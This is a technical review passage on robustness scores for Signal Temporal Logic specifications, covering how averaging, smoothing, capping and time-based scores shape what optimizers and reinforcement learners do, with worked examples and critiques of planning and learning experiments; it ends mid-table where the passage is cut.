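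The size of this score therefore no longer bounds the disturbance a run can tolerate. Mehdipour and colleagues write that any perturbation up to the score leaves satisfaction unchanged. This is true for "or" and "eventually", because an average of positive parts cannot exceed the largest margin, but the uneven run shows that it is false for "and" and "always".

The speed example shows how far an optimizer can take this. To keep a single position margin, let the car have to be at least 600 m down the road at exactly 60 seconds. If the engineer scales speed by a top speed of 30 m/s and distance by a road length of 1,800 m, the margins are (15 − v)/30 and (v − 10)/30, and the best speed is 12.5 m/s, as it is for the worst-moment score. With a road length of 3,000 m, the position margin becomes (v − 10)/50, and the score for speeds between 10 and 15 is

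√[ (45 − v)(40 + v) / 1500 ] − 1.

This score rises as v falls from just below 15 m/s toward 10 m/s. It is 0.0625 at 13.1 m/s, the speed that maximizes the worst-moment score, and 0.080 just above 10 m/s. At exactly 10 m/s the position margin is zero and the score drops to zero. No speed is therefore best, and an optimizer would keep moving closer to missing the deadline. This happens because the formula adds 1 to each margin. As a margin shrinks to zero, its factor shrinks only to 1, so a gain in another margin can outweigh the loss.

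Averaging also changes the scores for "eventually" and "or". Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals that each exceed a threshold by 0.5 within a window of four time steps. One does so at all four steps, one at two and one at a single step. The standard score is 0.5 for all three, but the arithmetic-geometric score is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. For an "or" of two conditions, margins of 1 and 0.2 score 0.6, while 1 and 1 score 1. An optimizer will therefore stay in a region that it only has to visit, and it will pursue both alternatives when one is enough. Longer stays protect against some failures, because noise at one moment can spoil a one-step visit but not a four-step one. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what else the robot could do with the time, which the specification doesn't cover.

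The cumulative score adds margins over time instead of averaging them, which has a stronger effect in the same direction. In *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019) consider a signal that must lie between 1 and 3 at some time in the next 10 steps. Two signals have a standard score of 1, but the one that reaches the range sooner and stays longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, against 2.5 for the other. Haghighi and colleagues keep separate positive and negative totals because satisfying and violating moments would otherwise cancel out. The positive total is above zero exactly when the standard score is, but the negative total has no such guarantee.

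Apart from the effects of smoothing, the positive total is zero for every violating run, so an optimizer that starts from such a run has almost no gradient to follow. To avoid this, the paper's algorithm first raises a smoothed standard score until the run satisfies the specification, then maximizes the positive total, and finally reduces cost until the total falls to a level ξ that the user chooses.

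### Scores that smooth the minimum and maximum

Another family keeps the minimum and maximum but rounds off their corners, so that gradient-based solvers can work. The usual replacements, with a sharpness parameter k > 0, are

min(a₁, …, a_m) ≈ −(1/k) ln( e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−ka_m) )

max(a₁, …, a_m) ≈ (1/k) ln( e^(ka₁) + … + e^(ka_m) ).

The log-sum-exp approximations of the minimum and maximum each differ from the true value by at most ln(m)/k, where m is the number of values being combined and k sets the sharpness of the approximation. The smoothed maximum overestimates the true maximum, so the score is unsound, meaning that a positive score no longer guarantees that the run satisfies the specification. For example, if a signal misses its target by 0.1 at each of ten moments and k = 10, the score for "eventually" is −0.1 + ln(10)/10 ≈ 0.13, even though the signal never reaches the target.

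Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the smoothed minimum and replace the maximum with a weighted average, Σ aᵢe^(kaᵢ) / Σ e^(kaᵢ), which never exceeds the true maximum. Both approximations now err downward, so a positive score guarantees satisfaction, provided that the formula applies "not" only to predicates. However, a signal that satisfies the formula can still have a negative score. For example, a signal that meets an "always" condition by 0.1 at each of ten moments scores about −0.13 at k = 10. Requiring a positive score therefore adds, in effect, a hidden margin, here 0.23, which disappears as k grows. Gilpin and colleagues present the ability to adjust this margin through k as an advantage.

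Smoothing does little to prevent the extreme solutions that maximization produces. At k = 10, with distance in meters, it moves the best speed in the example from 10.08 to 10.09 m/s. It also does little to reduce shadowing unless k is small, and a small k makes the approximation worse. With margins of 1 and 2, the larger margin receives 27% of the gradient at k = 1 but less than 0.005% at k = 10.

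Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, find a way to be smooth and sound at once. With equal weights, their score for an "and" of n conditions is

- every margin at least zero: √[ (εⁿ + y₁² × … × y_n²)^(1/n) ] − √ε
- otherwise: √ε − √[ (εᵖ + the sum of yᵢ²ᵖ over the violated conditions, divided by n)^(1/p) ]

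where ε is a small positive constant and p is a positive integer. When ε is tiny, the score of a satisfying run is close to the geometric mean of its margins. The sign always matches that of the minimum. By the first theorem of Varnai and Dimarogonas, then, the score cannot be idempotent, and it is not: at ε = 0.01, two margins of 0.1 score only 0.019. The discrepancy is negligible at the ε = 10⁻⁸ that Uzun and colleagues use. The price is a very thin band around the boundary of satisfaction in which the score is almost flat.

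While a run violates an "and", only the violated conditions affect the gradient, and the worst of them affects it most. Once the run satisfies every condition, those with smaller margins affect it more. In the speed example, with the position requirement again at exactly 60 seconds, the generalized mean also keeps the best speed the same when the units change. A satisfying run's score increases with the product (15 − v)(60v − 600), which is largest at 12.5 m/s, and switching to kilometers only multiplies the product by a constant. Zhang and colleagues warned that products do not solve the scale problem in falsification. The generalized mean solves it only partly, because units still matter for violating runs and for formulas with "or" or "eventually".

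The two runs with five margins show how differently these scores treat a weak worst moment:

| Score for "and" | {0.1, 10, 10, 10, 10} | {3, 3, 3, 3, 3} | Does the sign show satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 3 | Yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.1 | 3 | Yes |
| Smoothed minimum, k = 10 | 0.1 | 2.84 | Only if positive |
| Generalized mean, tiny ε | 3.98 | 3 | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 5.94 | 3 | Yes |
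| Plain average | 8.02 | 3 | No |

The generalized mean and the arithmetic-geometric mean are both sound, yet both give the uneven run a higher score. Soundness constrains only the sign of a score, not how the score ranks runs that satisfy the specification.

### A score for shifts in time

Time robustness measures how far events could shift in time without changing whether the specification is satisfied. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) uses two versions. The right version counts the consecutive time steps after t for which a predicate keeps the truth value it has at t, and the left version counts those before t. The count is positive if the predicate is true at t and negative if it is false. For example, if a predicate is true at times 3, 4 and 5 and false at 6, its right time robustness at time 3 is 2. Minimum and maximum then combine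 the counts as in the standard score.

Rodionova and colleagues prove that a positive value implies satisfaction and a negative one implies violation. A value of zero is consistent with either, and it occurs often. In the example, the value at time 5 is zero although the condition is true, and a condition that is false only at the last recorded moment also has the value zero there.

Because the score depends only on when predicates are true, changing a predicate's units doesn't change it. Satisfying a predicate by a wider margin doesn't raise the score either, so a car gains nothing by driving at 5 m/s instead of 14. An optimizer that maximizes the right version of the score for "always in [0, 60], speed at most 15" will keep the car within the limit for as long as possible after the 60 seconds end, but it may do so at 14.99 m/s, where a small error in speed would break the limit. The score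 also changes in jumps, so gradient methods do not apply. Rodionova and colleagues instead use mixed-integer linear programming, which searches over yes-or-no variables as well as continuous ones.

### Capping the margin

All the scores so far can keep rising after a run satisfies the specification. A cap stops this by replacing each margin ρ with min(ρ, c), where c is the largest margin the designer wants to reward.

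For an "and" of several conditions, a cap turns maximization into something close to satisficing. If a score is idempotent and bounded, capping every margin at c means that no run can score above c, and every run whose margins all reach c scores exactly c. In the corridor, a cap of 0.5 m gives the 13.4 m path the same score as the 15.7 m center line, so the planner can choose between them by length. Capping each margin at 3 also reverses the ranking under the arithmetic-geometric mean, because the uneven run's score falls from 5.94 to 2.09. But for "eventually", an averaging score still reaches its highest value only if the condition holds throughout the interval, so it still rewards long stays.

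The choice of units still matters, though less than before. With a cap of 0.2 in the speed example, speeds from 10.003 to 14.8 m/s get the maximum score if distance is measured in meters, but only speeds from 13.3 to 14.8 m/s get it if distance is measured in kilometers. A designer can remove this dependence by dividing each margin by the reserve required for its condition and capping the result at 1. With reserves of 0.5 m/s and 30 m, speeds from 10.5 to 14.5 m/s get the maximum score in any units.

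Caps also help when runs are random. In the earlier example, policy A always has a margin of 0.2, and policy B has a higher average but fails 40% of the time. Capping at 0.2 leaves A's average at 0.2 and lowers B's to 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28. The cap also lowers the maximum score from 5 to 0.2, so A's average now implies a satisfaction probability of 100%, instead of at least 4%.

Capping only positive margins still leaves a problem, because the size of violations counts in full. For example, one policy might fail 30% of the time by 0.01 and another 1% of the time by 10, with both having margins of at least 0.2 on their other runs.

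| | Satisfaction probability | Average, capped at 0.2 | Average, clipped at ±0.2 | Average, clipped at ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small failures | 0.70 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.0040 |
| Rare large failures | 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.0098 |

The one-sided cap favors frequent small failures over rare large ones. Clipping at −0.2 as well reverses this preference, because a failure by 10 then scores −0.2 instead of −10. That is an improvement if the designer cares only about how often the system fails. But if a failure by 10 means a serious crash and a failure by 0.01 means a scratch, the clip discards important information about severity.

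When the margin is clipped at ±c, the average clipped margin divided by c approaches 2p − 1 as c shrinks, where p is the satisfaction probability. Every run with a margin of at least c contributes 1, and every run that fails by at least c contributes −1. If all runs were of these two kinds, the result would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Each remaining run adds an error of at most 1, so the total error is at most the probability that a run's margin lies within c of zero. This probability goes to zero as c does, as long as a margin of exactly zero has probability zero. In the table, the policy with frequent small failures has 2p − 1 = 0.4. The wide clip (c = 0.2) gives 0.137/0.2 ≈ 0.69, and the narrow one (c = 0.01) gives 0.004/0.01 = 0.4.

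If the clip is too wide, maximizing the average clipped margin can still favor an unreliable policy. Suppose one policy always has a margin of 0.05, and another has a margin above 0.2 on 80% of its runs and fails by more than 0.2 on the rest. Clipping at ±0.2 gives averages of 0.05 for the first and 0.12 for the second, so the unreliable policy scores higher. Clipping at ±0.05 gives 0.05 and 0.03, so the reliable one scores higher. The designer needs a clip no wider than the margins that reliable policies achieve.

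Narrowing the clip removes the guidance that made the robustness score attractive. With a clip at ±0.2, the two early attempts that left the car 15 m and 5 m short of its target both score −0.2. Randomness restores a little of the slope. If the shortfall is normally distributed with a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, a small improvement to every run raises the average clipped score only through the runs that score between −0.2 and 0.2, about one in 1.4 million. An estimate from a few thousand runs would show no progress. With the one-sided cap, nearly every run would contribute to the slope.

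Unlike a clip, a smooth curve such as the tanh that Bortolussi and colleagues use never has a slope of exactly zero. But after tanh is applied, the scores of the car's two early attempts differ by only 0.0001. Plain tanh, which levels off near ±1, is also too wide to rank policy A above policy B. The narrower curve 0.2 × tanh(ρ/0.2) ranks A higher, with an average of 0.15 against 0.04 for B, but it is even flatter far from the boundary, where a learner usually starts.

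## Planning experiments that compare scores on a known model

The formula for a score shows what it rewards, but how much plans made with different scores differ in practice depends on the system, the specification and the disturbances. A planner with an accurate model can compute the score of any sequence of controls before trying it. If its plan is bad, the objective is more likely to be the cause than in reinforcement learning, where an agent may also fail because it has not explored enough.

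### Two ways to search for the best plan

Mixed-integer programming can maximize the worst-moment score exactly if the system's dynamics and the predicates are linear. The difficult parts of a specification are "or" and "eventually", because the planner must choose which condition to meet, or when. The program represents this choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1. To make r the largest of r₁, …, rₙ, it requires, for every i,

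r ≥ rᵢ and r ≤ rᵢ + M(1 − bᵢ),

where exactly one bᵢ equals 1 and M is a large constant. If b₃ = 1, then r must equal r₃, and r₃ must be the largest. The other upper limits are too loose to matter.

A mixed-integer solver returns a plan with the highest possible score, so any defect in the plan comes from the objective or the model. However, Gilpin and colleagues note that computing time can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables. For a robot with a 15-step task, Mehdipour and colleagues needed 70 integer and 95 continuous variables, and had to replace the robot's steering equations with linear ones.

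Gradient ascent works with nonlinear systems. It starts from a random sequence of controls, simulates the run, calculates how a small change in each control would alter the score, adjusts all the controls slightly to raise the score, and repeats. It needs a score that is smooth at least almost everywhere. It may stop at a plan that scores higher than similar plans but far below the best one, so a bad plan may result from the search rather than the score.

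### Two plans for filling a tank

Lindemann and Dimarogonas compare the worst-moment score with their average-space score on a simple system, a leaking water tank filled by a pump. The water level must be at least 1 from 144 to 216 seconds and again from 372 to 444 seconds. The pump's rate and total supply are limited. One plan maximizes the worst-moment score, and the other maximizes the average margin while a separate constraint keeps the level at or above 1 during both periods. Both problems are linear programs, so the solver can find the exact optimum of each.

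| | Worst-moment plan | Average plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the margins at all samples | 3.01 | 5.12 |
| Smallest margin | 0.215 | 0 |

The two periods contain 14 samples, taken every 12 seconds, and 14 × 0.215 = 3.01. The worst-moment plan therefore holds the level at 1.215 throughout both periods. The average plan pumps more water near the start of a period, because water that enters early raises the level at more samples. It then lets the level fall back to exactly 1 by the end.

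Lindemann and Dimarogonas point out that a small disturbance at 216 seconds can break the average plan but not the worst-moment plan, whereas between 150 and 200 seconds the average plan tolerates a larger disturbance. The second claim holds only if the disturbance affects the level at a single moment. When water leaks out, 79% of any change in the level remains 12 seconds later, so a loss of 0.2 at 156 seconds still lowers the level by 0.06 at 216 seconds, where the average plan has no margin left. Unless the controller replans and pumps more water, even a tiny leak breaks the average plan, while the worst-moment plan withstands any single loss up to 0.215.

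The higher sum is weak evidence for the average score, because the plan maximizes the average, which is almost the same quantity as the sum. Lindemann and Dimarogonas say the average score is unsuitable for judging worst-case disturbances. They recommend the worst-moment score for safety-critical systems and the average for systems whose constraints are mostly soft. An intermediate option is to maximize the average while requiring a level of at least 1.1, which would keep a margin of 0.1 at every sample.

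### Staying longer in a target region

A robot that only has to visit a region at some time gets the full worst-moment score by touching the region's center once. In the 15-step task of Mehdipour and colleagues, a robot must stay in its starting area for five steps, visit two regions in turn and avoid an obstacle. The mixed-integer solver found two different paths with a margin of 1, the largest possible because the center of each target region is only 1 from its nearest edge. Both paths therefore have the same worst-moment score. Gradient ascent using the arithmetic-geometric mean score found a path that stayed in the first region for two steps.

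To test whether longer stays help, Mehdipour and colleagues planned a simpler task, in which a robot must visit one square region between steps 1 and 5 and another between steps 6 and 10. Each square is 1 unit wide. Optimizing a smoothed version of the worst-moment score still produced a plan with the maximum true margin of 0.5, in which the robot visited each center for a single step. In the arithmetic-geometric plan, the robot stayed two steps in the first region and three in the second. In 100 simulations with random noise added to the controls, the smoothed worst-moment plan failed 58% of the time and the arithmetic-geometric plan 41%.

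The paper does not give the size of the noise, which matters because the robot's position is the sum of its past movements and it follows the plan without correcting its errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per step, the standard deviation of the position error reaches 0.49 by step 6, about half the width of a region. A margin of 0.5 gives little protection against that. Staying for three steps gives the robot more chances to be inside the region, but these chances are not independent, because a robot that is off course at one step is usually still off course at the next.

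The task also suits the arithmetic-geometric mean because it contains only "eventually" conditions. Maximizing this score can sacrifice worst-moment margin when conditions are combined with "and" or "always", but a task without obstacles is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

Haghighi and colleagues found a similar effect with their cumulative score, which adds up margins over time. Two simulated vehicles had to visit one of two regions within 6 seconds, reach a destination within another 4 seconds and stay there for 2 seconds, while avoiding an unsafe area and each other. With the cumulative score, the vehicles arrived sooner and stayed longer than with the smoothed worst-moment score, but the planner took 18.3 seconds to find their paths instead of 13.4.

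In another task, a quantity had to visit two ranges, 2 to 4 and −4 to −2, at least once each in every four-step window. Both plans satisfied the specification without noise, but the worst-moment plan only passed through the ranges and overshot them three times. When Haghighi and colleagues simulated the same plans with random noise, the cumulative plan satisfied the specification in 44.9% of simulations and the worst-moment plan in 10.5%.

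The paper reports a margin of error of 1 percentage point, which looks too small for 328 and 273 simulations. Standard formulas give about 5 and 4 points, but these are still far smaller than the 34-point gap. A more serious limitation is that neither plan responded to the noise. Over 15 steps, the noise acting directly on the quantity adds up to a standard deviation of 1.2, more than half the width of either range. A controller that replanned at every step could correct much of this error, so the gap between the scores might be smaller. Haghighi and colleagues present the result only as a sign of the score's potential.

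### How much smoothing to use

Gilpin and colleagues show that the same score can produce either kind of behavior. With both smoothing parameters set to 2, a robot reached its targets quickly and stayed for several extra steps. With both set to 10, the score was close to the worst-moment score, and in a different task the planner found a path through a narrow tunnel between two obstacles.

Heavier smoothing could have ruled out that path, because a planner that requires a positive smoothed score in effect requires extra margin. For an obstacle condition that must hold at 21 time steps, the extra margin can reach 1.5 when the smoothing parameter k is 2, but only 0.3 when k is 10. Gilpin and colleagues also failed to find a path through the tunnel with the arithmetic-geometric mean. That score is positive for every path that meets all the conditions with some margin, so the search must have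 caused that failure.

Their numerical comparison has the same difficulty. They ran each method from random starting positions and random initial controls for 20 runs or 100 seconds, whichever gave more runs, then calculated the ordinary worst-moment margin of the resulting paths.

| Score that the planner maximized | Mean worst-moment margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues, k = 1 | 0.174 | 0.128 |
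| Log-sum-exp smoothing | −0.120 | 0.336 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −5.467 | 1.240 |

A mean of −5.467 implies that the arithmetic-geometric planner usually failed by a wide margin. The paths with the highest arithmetic-geometric scores may still be good, because a run that meets the specification always scores above one that violates it. Gilpin and colleagues suspect that the planner got stuck at local optima, and they ran this method with different software from the other two. The table is better evidence of how easy each score is to optimize than of which behavior maximizes it.

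### Tolerance for running early or late

Rodionova and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to maximize time robustness. In their first case study, a drone must stay at or above an altitude of 20 from steps 20 to 30, and at or below 10 from steps 60 to 70. It can climb or descend by at most 1.5 per step. They maximized the version of the score that counts how long each condition remains true afterwards, which protects against the drone running early. The best plan has a score of 23, so the drone could start up to 23 steps early and still satisfy the specification.

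The same plan violates the specification if it runs a single step late. To score 23, the drone has to stay at or above 20 until step 53. The descent to 10 takes at least 7 steps at full speed, so the drone cannot arrive before step 60, when the second condition begins. A plan with less protection against early starts could begin the descent sooner.

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* with a score that counts in both directions and keeps the smaller count for each condition. Their robot must reach zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23. They planned this task three times, each with a different objective.

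| What the planner maximized | Guaranteed tolerance for running early (steps) | Guaranteed tolerance for running late (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for running early | 10 | 0 |
| Tolerance for running late | 3 | 6 |
| Combined score | 6 | 4 |

Maximizing one kind of tolerance eliminated the other in the first plan and reduced it in the second. The combined score gave a more balanced plan but took 12.4 seconds to compute, compared with 3.0 and 4.8 seconds for the one-directional scores.

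In their 2021 experiments, Rodionova and colleagues also compared maximizing a score with requiring a fixed value. Two robots had to take turns watching an area and recharging. The solver took 49.7 seconds to find the plan with the highest time robustness, 14 steps. It took 2.1 seconds when the required value was exactly 5, and 1.0 second when it was 1. The number of variables was the same in all three cases. If delays or early starts never exceed five steps, the extra computing time adds no useful protection. The researchers did not simulate timing errors, so the experiment measures only the computing time needed for the additional tolerance.

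### When part of the run is already past

A replanning controller has a problem that does not arise when it plans the whole run in advance. Suppose a robot has to start in a narrow gap, 0.1 m from the nearest wall. Its worst-moment score can then never exceed 0.1. Later plans that keep very different distances from a person may all score 0.1, so the score does not help the controller choose the safest one. This is a case of shadowing in which the minimum occurred in the past.

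*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called robustness-to-go. It replaces the value of each predicate at past moments with +∞ if the predicate was true and −∞ if it was false. Predicates at future moments keep their ordinary values, and the usual minimum and maximum rules combine all the values. Barely satisfying a predicate in the past no longer limits the score, but a past violation of an "always" condition still makes it negative, so the score is sound. The controller can compute it by rewriting the specification after each observation so that only the unfinished part remains.

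In their example, the robot starts in such a gap and must reach a goal without hitting a person. A plan based on the ordinary score passes within 0.13 m of the person, while one based on robustness-to-go keeps at least 0.79 m away.

Ilyes and colleagues then tested three objectives in simulations where the robot replanned repeatedly and its surroundings moved at random. In one task, the robot had to stay inside a moving circle for 20 seconds. In the other, it had to reach a goal while avoiding walls and a moving person. They ran each objective 50 times on each task.

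| Task | Score that the controller maximized | Successful runs out of 50 | Mean worst-moment margin | Mean path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | Worst-moment | 40 | 0.238 | 5.11 |
| Stay in the circle | Robustness-to-go | 48 | 0.354 | 5.74 |
| Stay in the circle | Arithmetic-geometric mean | 49 | 0.369 | 6.87 |
| Reach the goal | Worst-moment | 34 | 0.077 | 6.05 |
| Reach the goal | Robustness-to-go | 37 | 0.069 | 7.25 |
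| Reach the goal | Arithmetic-geometric mean | 36 | 0.046 | 7.62 |

In the circle task, robustness-to-go raised the number of successes from 40 to 48, but its paths were 12% longer. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The arithmetic-geometric mean had one more success than robustness-to-go and a slightly higher average margin, but its paths were 20% longer, so it would be a worse choice for a robot with a limited battery.

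The differences in success on the second task are too small to distinguish from chance. The two alternatives still produced paths 20% and 26% longer than the worst-moment score did. The length comparison is a little uncertain because the averages include only successful runs, and a more reliable method may succeed in difficult runs that require longer detours.

The second task also shows the weakness that the earlier noise test could not. With the arithmetic-geometric mean, the robot kept farther from the person on average but passed closer to the walls near the start, and its average worst-moment margin was the lowest of the three. A drawback of robustness-to-go is that the robot tends to leave the goal after entering it, because the "eventually" condition is then permanently met and the robot gains nothing by staying. Ilyes and colleagues argue that this is sensible, because no later disturbance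 can undo the visit. The controller still seeks the largest possible margin on the conditions that can change.

### How far these comparisons go

All these experiments are simulations, mostly of a single point-like robot or vehicle with a few regions to visit. The researchers who proposed a score usually also chose the task and the measure of success. Mehdipour and colleagues allow for a control cost in their method but set its weight to zero in the experiments to make the differences between scores clearer, so their results cannot show how much effort the extra robustness requires. Ilyes and colleagues report path lengths, which are more informative, but only for two tasks, and they do not measure energy.

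The noise tests also compare one score-maximizing planner with another. Neither Mehdipour and colleagues nor Haghighi and colleagues include a planner that enforces a margin suited to the noise and then minimizes path length or effort. Without that comparison, a lower failure rate shows that one score is better to maximize than another under those conditions, but not whether the planner needed to maximize a score at all.

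## Learning experiments that reward margin or satisfaction

A reinforcement learner needs a reward after each action, but a robustness score is computed over a whole run and is not a sum of such rewards. Researchers therefore have to convert the score into per-action rewards, and the conversion can change what the learner maximizes.

### From a whole-run score to step-by-step rewards

Aksaray and colleagues, who trained agents on both satisfaction probability and expected robustness, describe two obstacles. One is that the agent needs memory, because its current position alone does not determine the best action. Suppose an agent at x = 2 must get past x = 3 at some time before a deadline. With one step left it has to head straight there, but with many steps left it can go elsewhere first. If it also has to stay past x = 3 for several steps, the best action depends on how long it has already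 been there.

The other obstacle is that their learning algorithm, Q-learning, needs a reward at every step, but "eventually" takes a maximum over the run and "always" takes a minimum, and neither value is final until the run ends. For each state and action, Q-learning keeps an estimate of the total reward still to come and corrects it after each step.

To supply the memory, they treat the last τ states as a single state, where τ is just large enough to evaluate the part of the formula inside the outermost "always" or "eventually". To supply the rewards, they start from the log-sum-exp approximation of a maximum, (1/β) ln( e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ) ). They drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β, and pay out the terms of the sum one at a time. If r is the score of the inner formula over the last τ states, the reward is

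- e^(βr) if the outermost operator is "eventually"
- −e^(−βr) if the outermost operator is "always".

To train for satisfaction instead of margin, they replace r with 1 when the inner formula holds and 0 when it does not. They set β to 50 in both experiments.

### Two tasks, each trained both ways

In these experiments, an agent moves between neighboring cells of a grid, and each move reaches the intended cell 93% of the time. In the first task, the agent has seven steps to reach a region in the corner of a 36-cell grid. In the second, on a 16-cell grid, it must visit cells A and B in every window of three time steps. After training, Aksaray and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of each policy in the first task and 500 in the second.

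| Task | Trained on | Expected robustness | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region | Satisfaction | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| Reach a region | Margin | 1.497 | 1.000 |
| Repeated visits | Satisfaction | 0.084 | 0.732 |
| Repeated visits | Margin | 0.422 | 0.936 |

In the first task, the region's corner cell scores 1.5 and its other three cells score 0.5 each. The margin-trained agent averaged 1.497, so it almost always went on to the corner, the deepest point of the region, while the other agent rarely did. Going deeper takes only one more diagonal move and both policies nearly always succeed, so the preference for the deepest point does no harm here. It could if the corner were far away or risky to enter.

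The second task has a more surprising result: the agent trained on satisfaction satisfied the specification with probability 0.732, compared with about 0.936 for the agent trained on margin. The satisfaction-trained agent therefore did not find the best policy for its own objective, and the experiment shows which reward made a good policy easier to find. This is consistent with the earlier examples in which the policy with the highest expected robustness often fails, because those examples compare the best policies under each objective.

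Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. The margin reward is much higher for an agent that almost alternates between A and B than for one that wanders far from both, but the yes-or-no reward is the same for either agent. Without partial credit, the agent in effect searches at random until it satisfies the formula.

The layout of the grid supports this explanation. A and B are single cells and the agent is always at a cell's center, so every satisfying run scores exactly 0.5. The margin-trained agent therefore cannot gain anything by satisfying the specification with a larger margin. The only important difference between its reward and the other agent's is that its reward varies with how badly a run violates the specification.

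Two details weaken the comparison. The convergence theorem the paper cites requires the learning rates to sum to infinity, but the rate shrinks by 5% after every episode, so the rates sum to only 19. The paper also reports only one trained policy for each objective, so luck in training may explain part of the gap.

### What the exponential does to the objective

Dropping the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best if each policy can produce only one run. The logarithm is increasing, so the run with the largest sum also has the largest logarithm. Aksaray and colleagues use this fact to argue that maximizing the expected sum is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of the sum. That step in their proof fails when runs are random, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

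A calculation, not an experimental result, shows how much this can matter. In an "eventually" task, suppose a steady policy always reaches a margin of 1. A risky policy reaches 1.1 half the time and stays at −1 otherwise. Each run reaches its best margin once, and the other moments add almost nothing to the reward. With β = 50, the expected rewards are

- steady policy: e⁵⁰
- risky policy: ½e⁵⁵ + ½e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 74 × e⁵⁰.

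The risky policy earns about 74 times as much, although it violates the specification half the time and its expected robustness is 0.05 instead of 1. It would still earn more even if it succeeded in only one run out of 100. According to the paper's theorem, the learned policy's expected robustness in a seven-step task should be at most ln(8)/50 ≈ 0.04 below the best possible, but in this example it is 0.95 below.

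*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) analyzes a closely related objective, the expected exponential of the total reward. A positive exponent makes the agent risk-seeking and a negative one makes it risk-averse. "Eventually" and "always" differ in the same way here. In the repeated-visits task, a window violated by 1.5 is penalized e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as much as a window violated by 0.5. The margin-trained agent was therefore avoiding large violations above almost everything else, rather than maximizing expected robustness.

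Summing the rewards also changes the objective, even in the yes-or-no version. For "eventually", every satisfied step earns the same large reward, so the agent learns to satisfy the inner formula as often as possible instead of once. A policy that visits a region five times on 30% of its runs and never on the others fails 70% of the time, but it averages 1.5 visits and so earns more than a policy that visits once on every run.

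For "always", the yes-or-no reward subtracts 1 for each violated window and practically nothing otherwise. The repeated-visits task has 13 windows. A policy that violates one window in half of its runs loses 0.5 on average, while one that violates all 13 in a tenth of its runs loses 1.3. The first policy gets a higher reward, but it satisfies the specification in only 50% of runs, compared with 90% for the second. The agent that reached 0.732 was therefore not trained on exactly the satisfaction probability either.

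None of this appears in the reach task, where arriving early and staying there is also the most reliable way to reach the target.

Later researchers kept the exponential reward. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replaced the stored history with flags that record how recently the agent met each part of the formula. By their counting rule, the repeated-visits task needs 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 states instead of 676. They used the yes-or-no version of the reward and stated the same bound for it. At β = 50, the policy with five visits on 30% of its runs is a counterexample to that bound. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) also uses the yes-or-no version, with neural networks.

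### Using the score only as a guide

Varnai and Dimarogonas compare three scores on a task for a simulated robot with a top speed of 1. For ten seconds, the robot must visit each of two small circles at least once in every four-second window, with a margin of at least 0.05 and as little control effort as possible. Each score enters the cost only as a penalty for falling short, so it guides the learner toward satisfaction but does not reward extra margin afterwards.

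The learning algorithm tries random variations of the current controller and moves toward those with the lowest cost. It can settle on either of two routes, but one is infeasible because the robot would have to exceed its top speed. In some runs, a feedback controller also guided the robot toward the circles on a suitable schedule, either weakly or strongly. The table shows how often the algorithm found a feasible solution in 25 runs of each combination.

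| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard worst-moment score | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among the successful runs, those with their score satisfied the specification 20–25% sooner than those with the standard score. Without guidance, however, 15 runs with their score found a feasible solution, compared with 21 with the standard score. If the two scores were equally reliable, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The experiment therefore supports using their score to speed up learning when the search starts in roughly the right direction, but it doesn't show that their score is more reliable in general.

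The arithmetic-geometric mean did much worse, even though it also lets every condition contribute. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the algorithm handles the score's jump at the boundary of satisfaction badly, and that the score rewards large improvements in single conditions too much. Their printed formula for a violated "and" averages the positive margins, whereas the original averages the negative ones. This is probably a misprint, since they list the score as sound, but if their implementation had the same error, it would have given the learner misleading rewards, which may be a simpler explanation for the poor result.

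### Partial credit in harder tasks

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) tested partial credit directly by training the same algorithm on margin and on success alone, across six tasks with 20 training runs each. Their specifications are trees whose leaves are STL formulas and whose branches represent requirements such as one subtask following another.

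Their own method converts the score into rewards without exponentials. If Φₜ is the score of the run up to step t, the basic reward at step t is Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁, apart from a scale factor and a discount. These differences sum to the final score minus the initial one, so the learner's total reward matches the score of the whole run.

They add two terms to this reward. The first penalizes each further step in violation after a run breaks an "always" condition, because nothing the agent does later can repair the score. The second counters shadowing by rewarding progress on every subtask that must hold at the same time. They cancel this bonus at the end of the run so that it does not affect which policy is best. They also train the agent on parts of the task before the whole, which they call a curriculum.

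The table gives the share of evaluation runs that satisfied the specification. The last column is for a reward derived from an automaton, which tracks progress through the task but not margins.

| Task | Margin | Margin terms and curriculum | Success only | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
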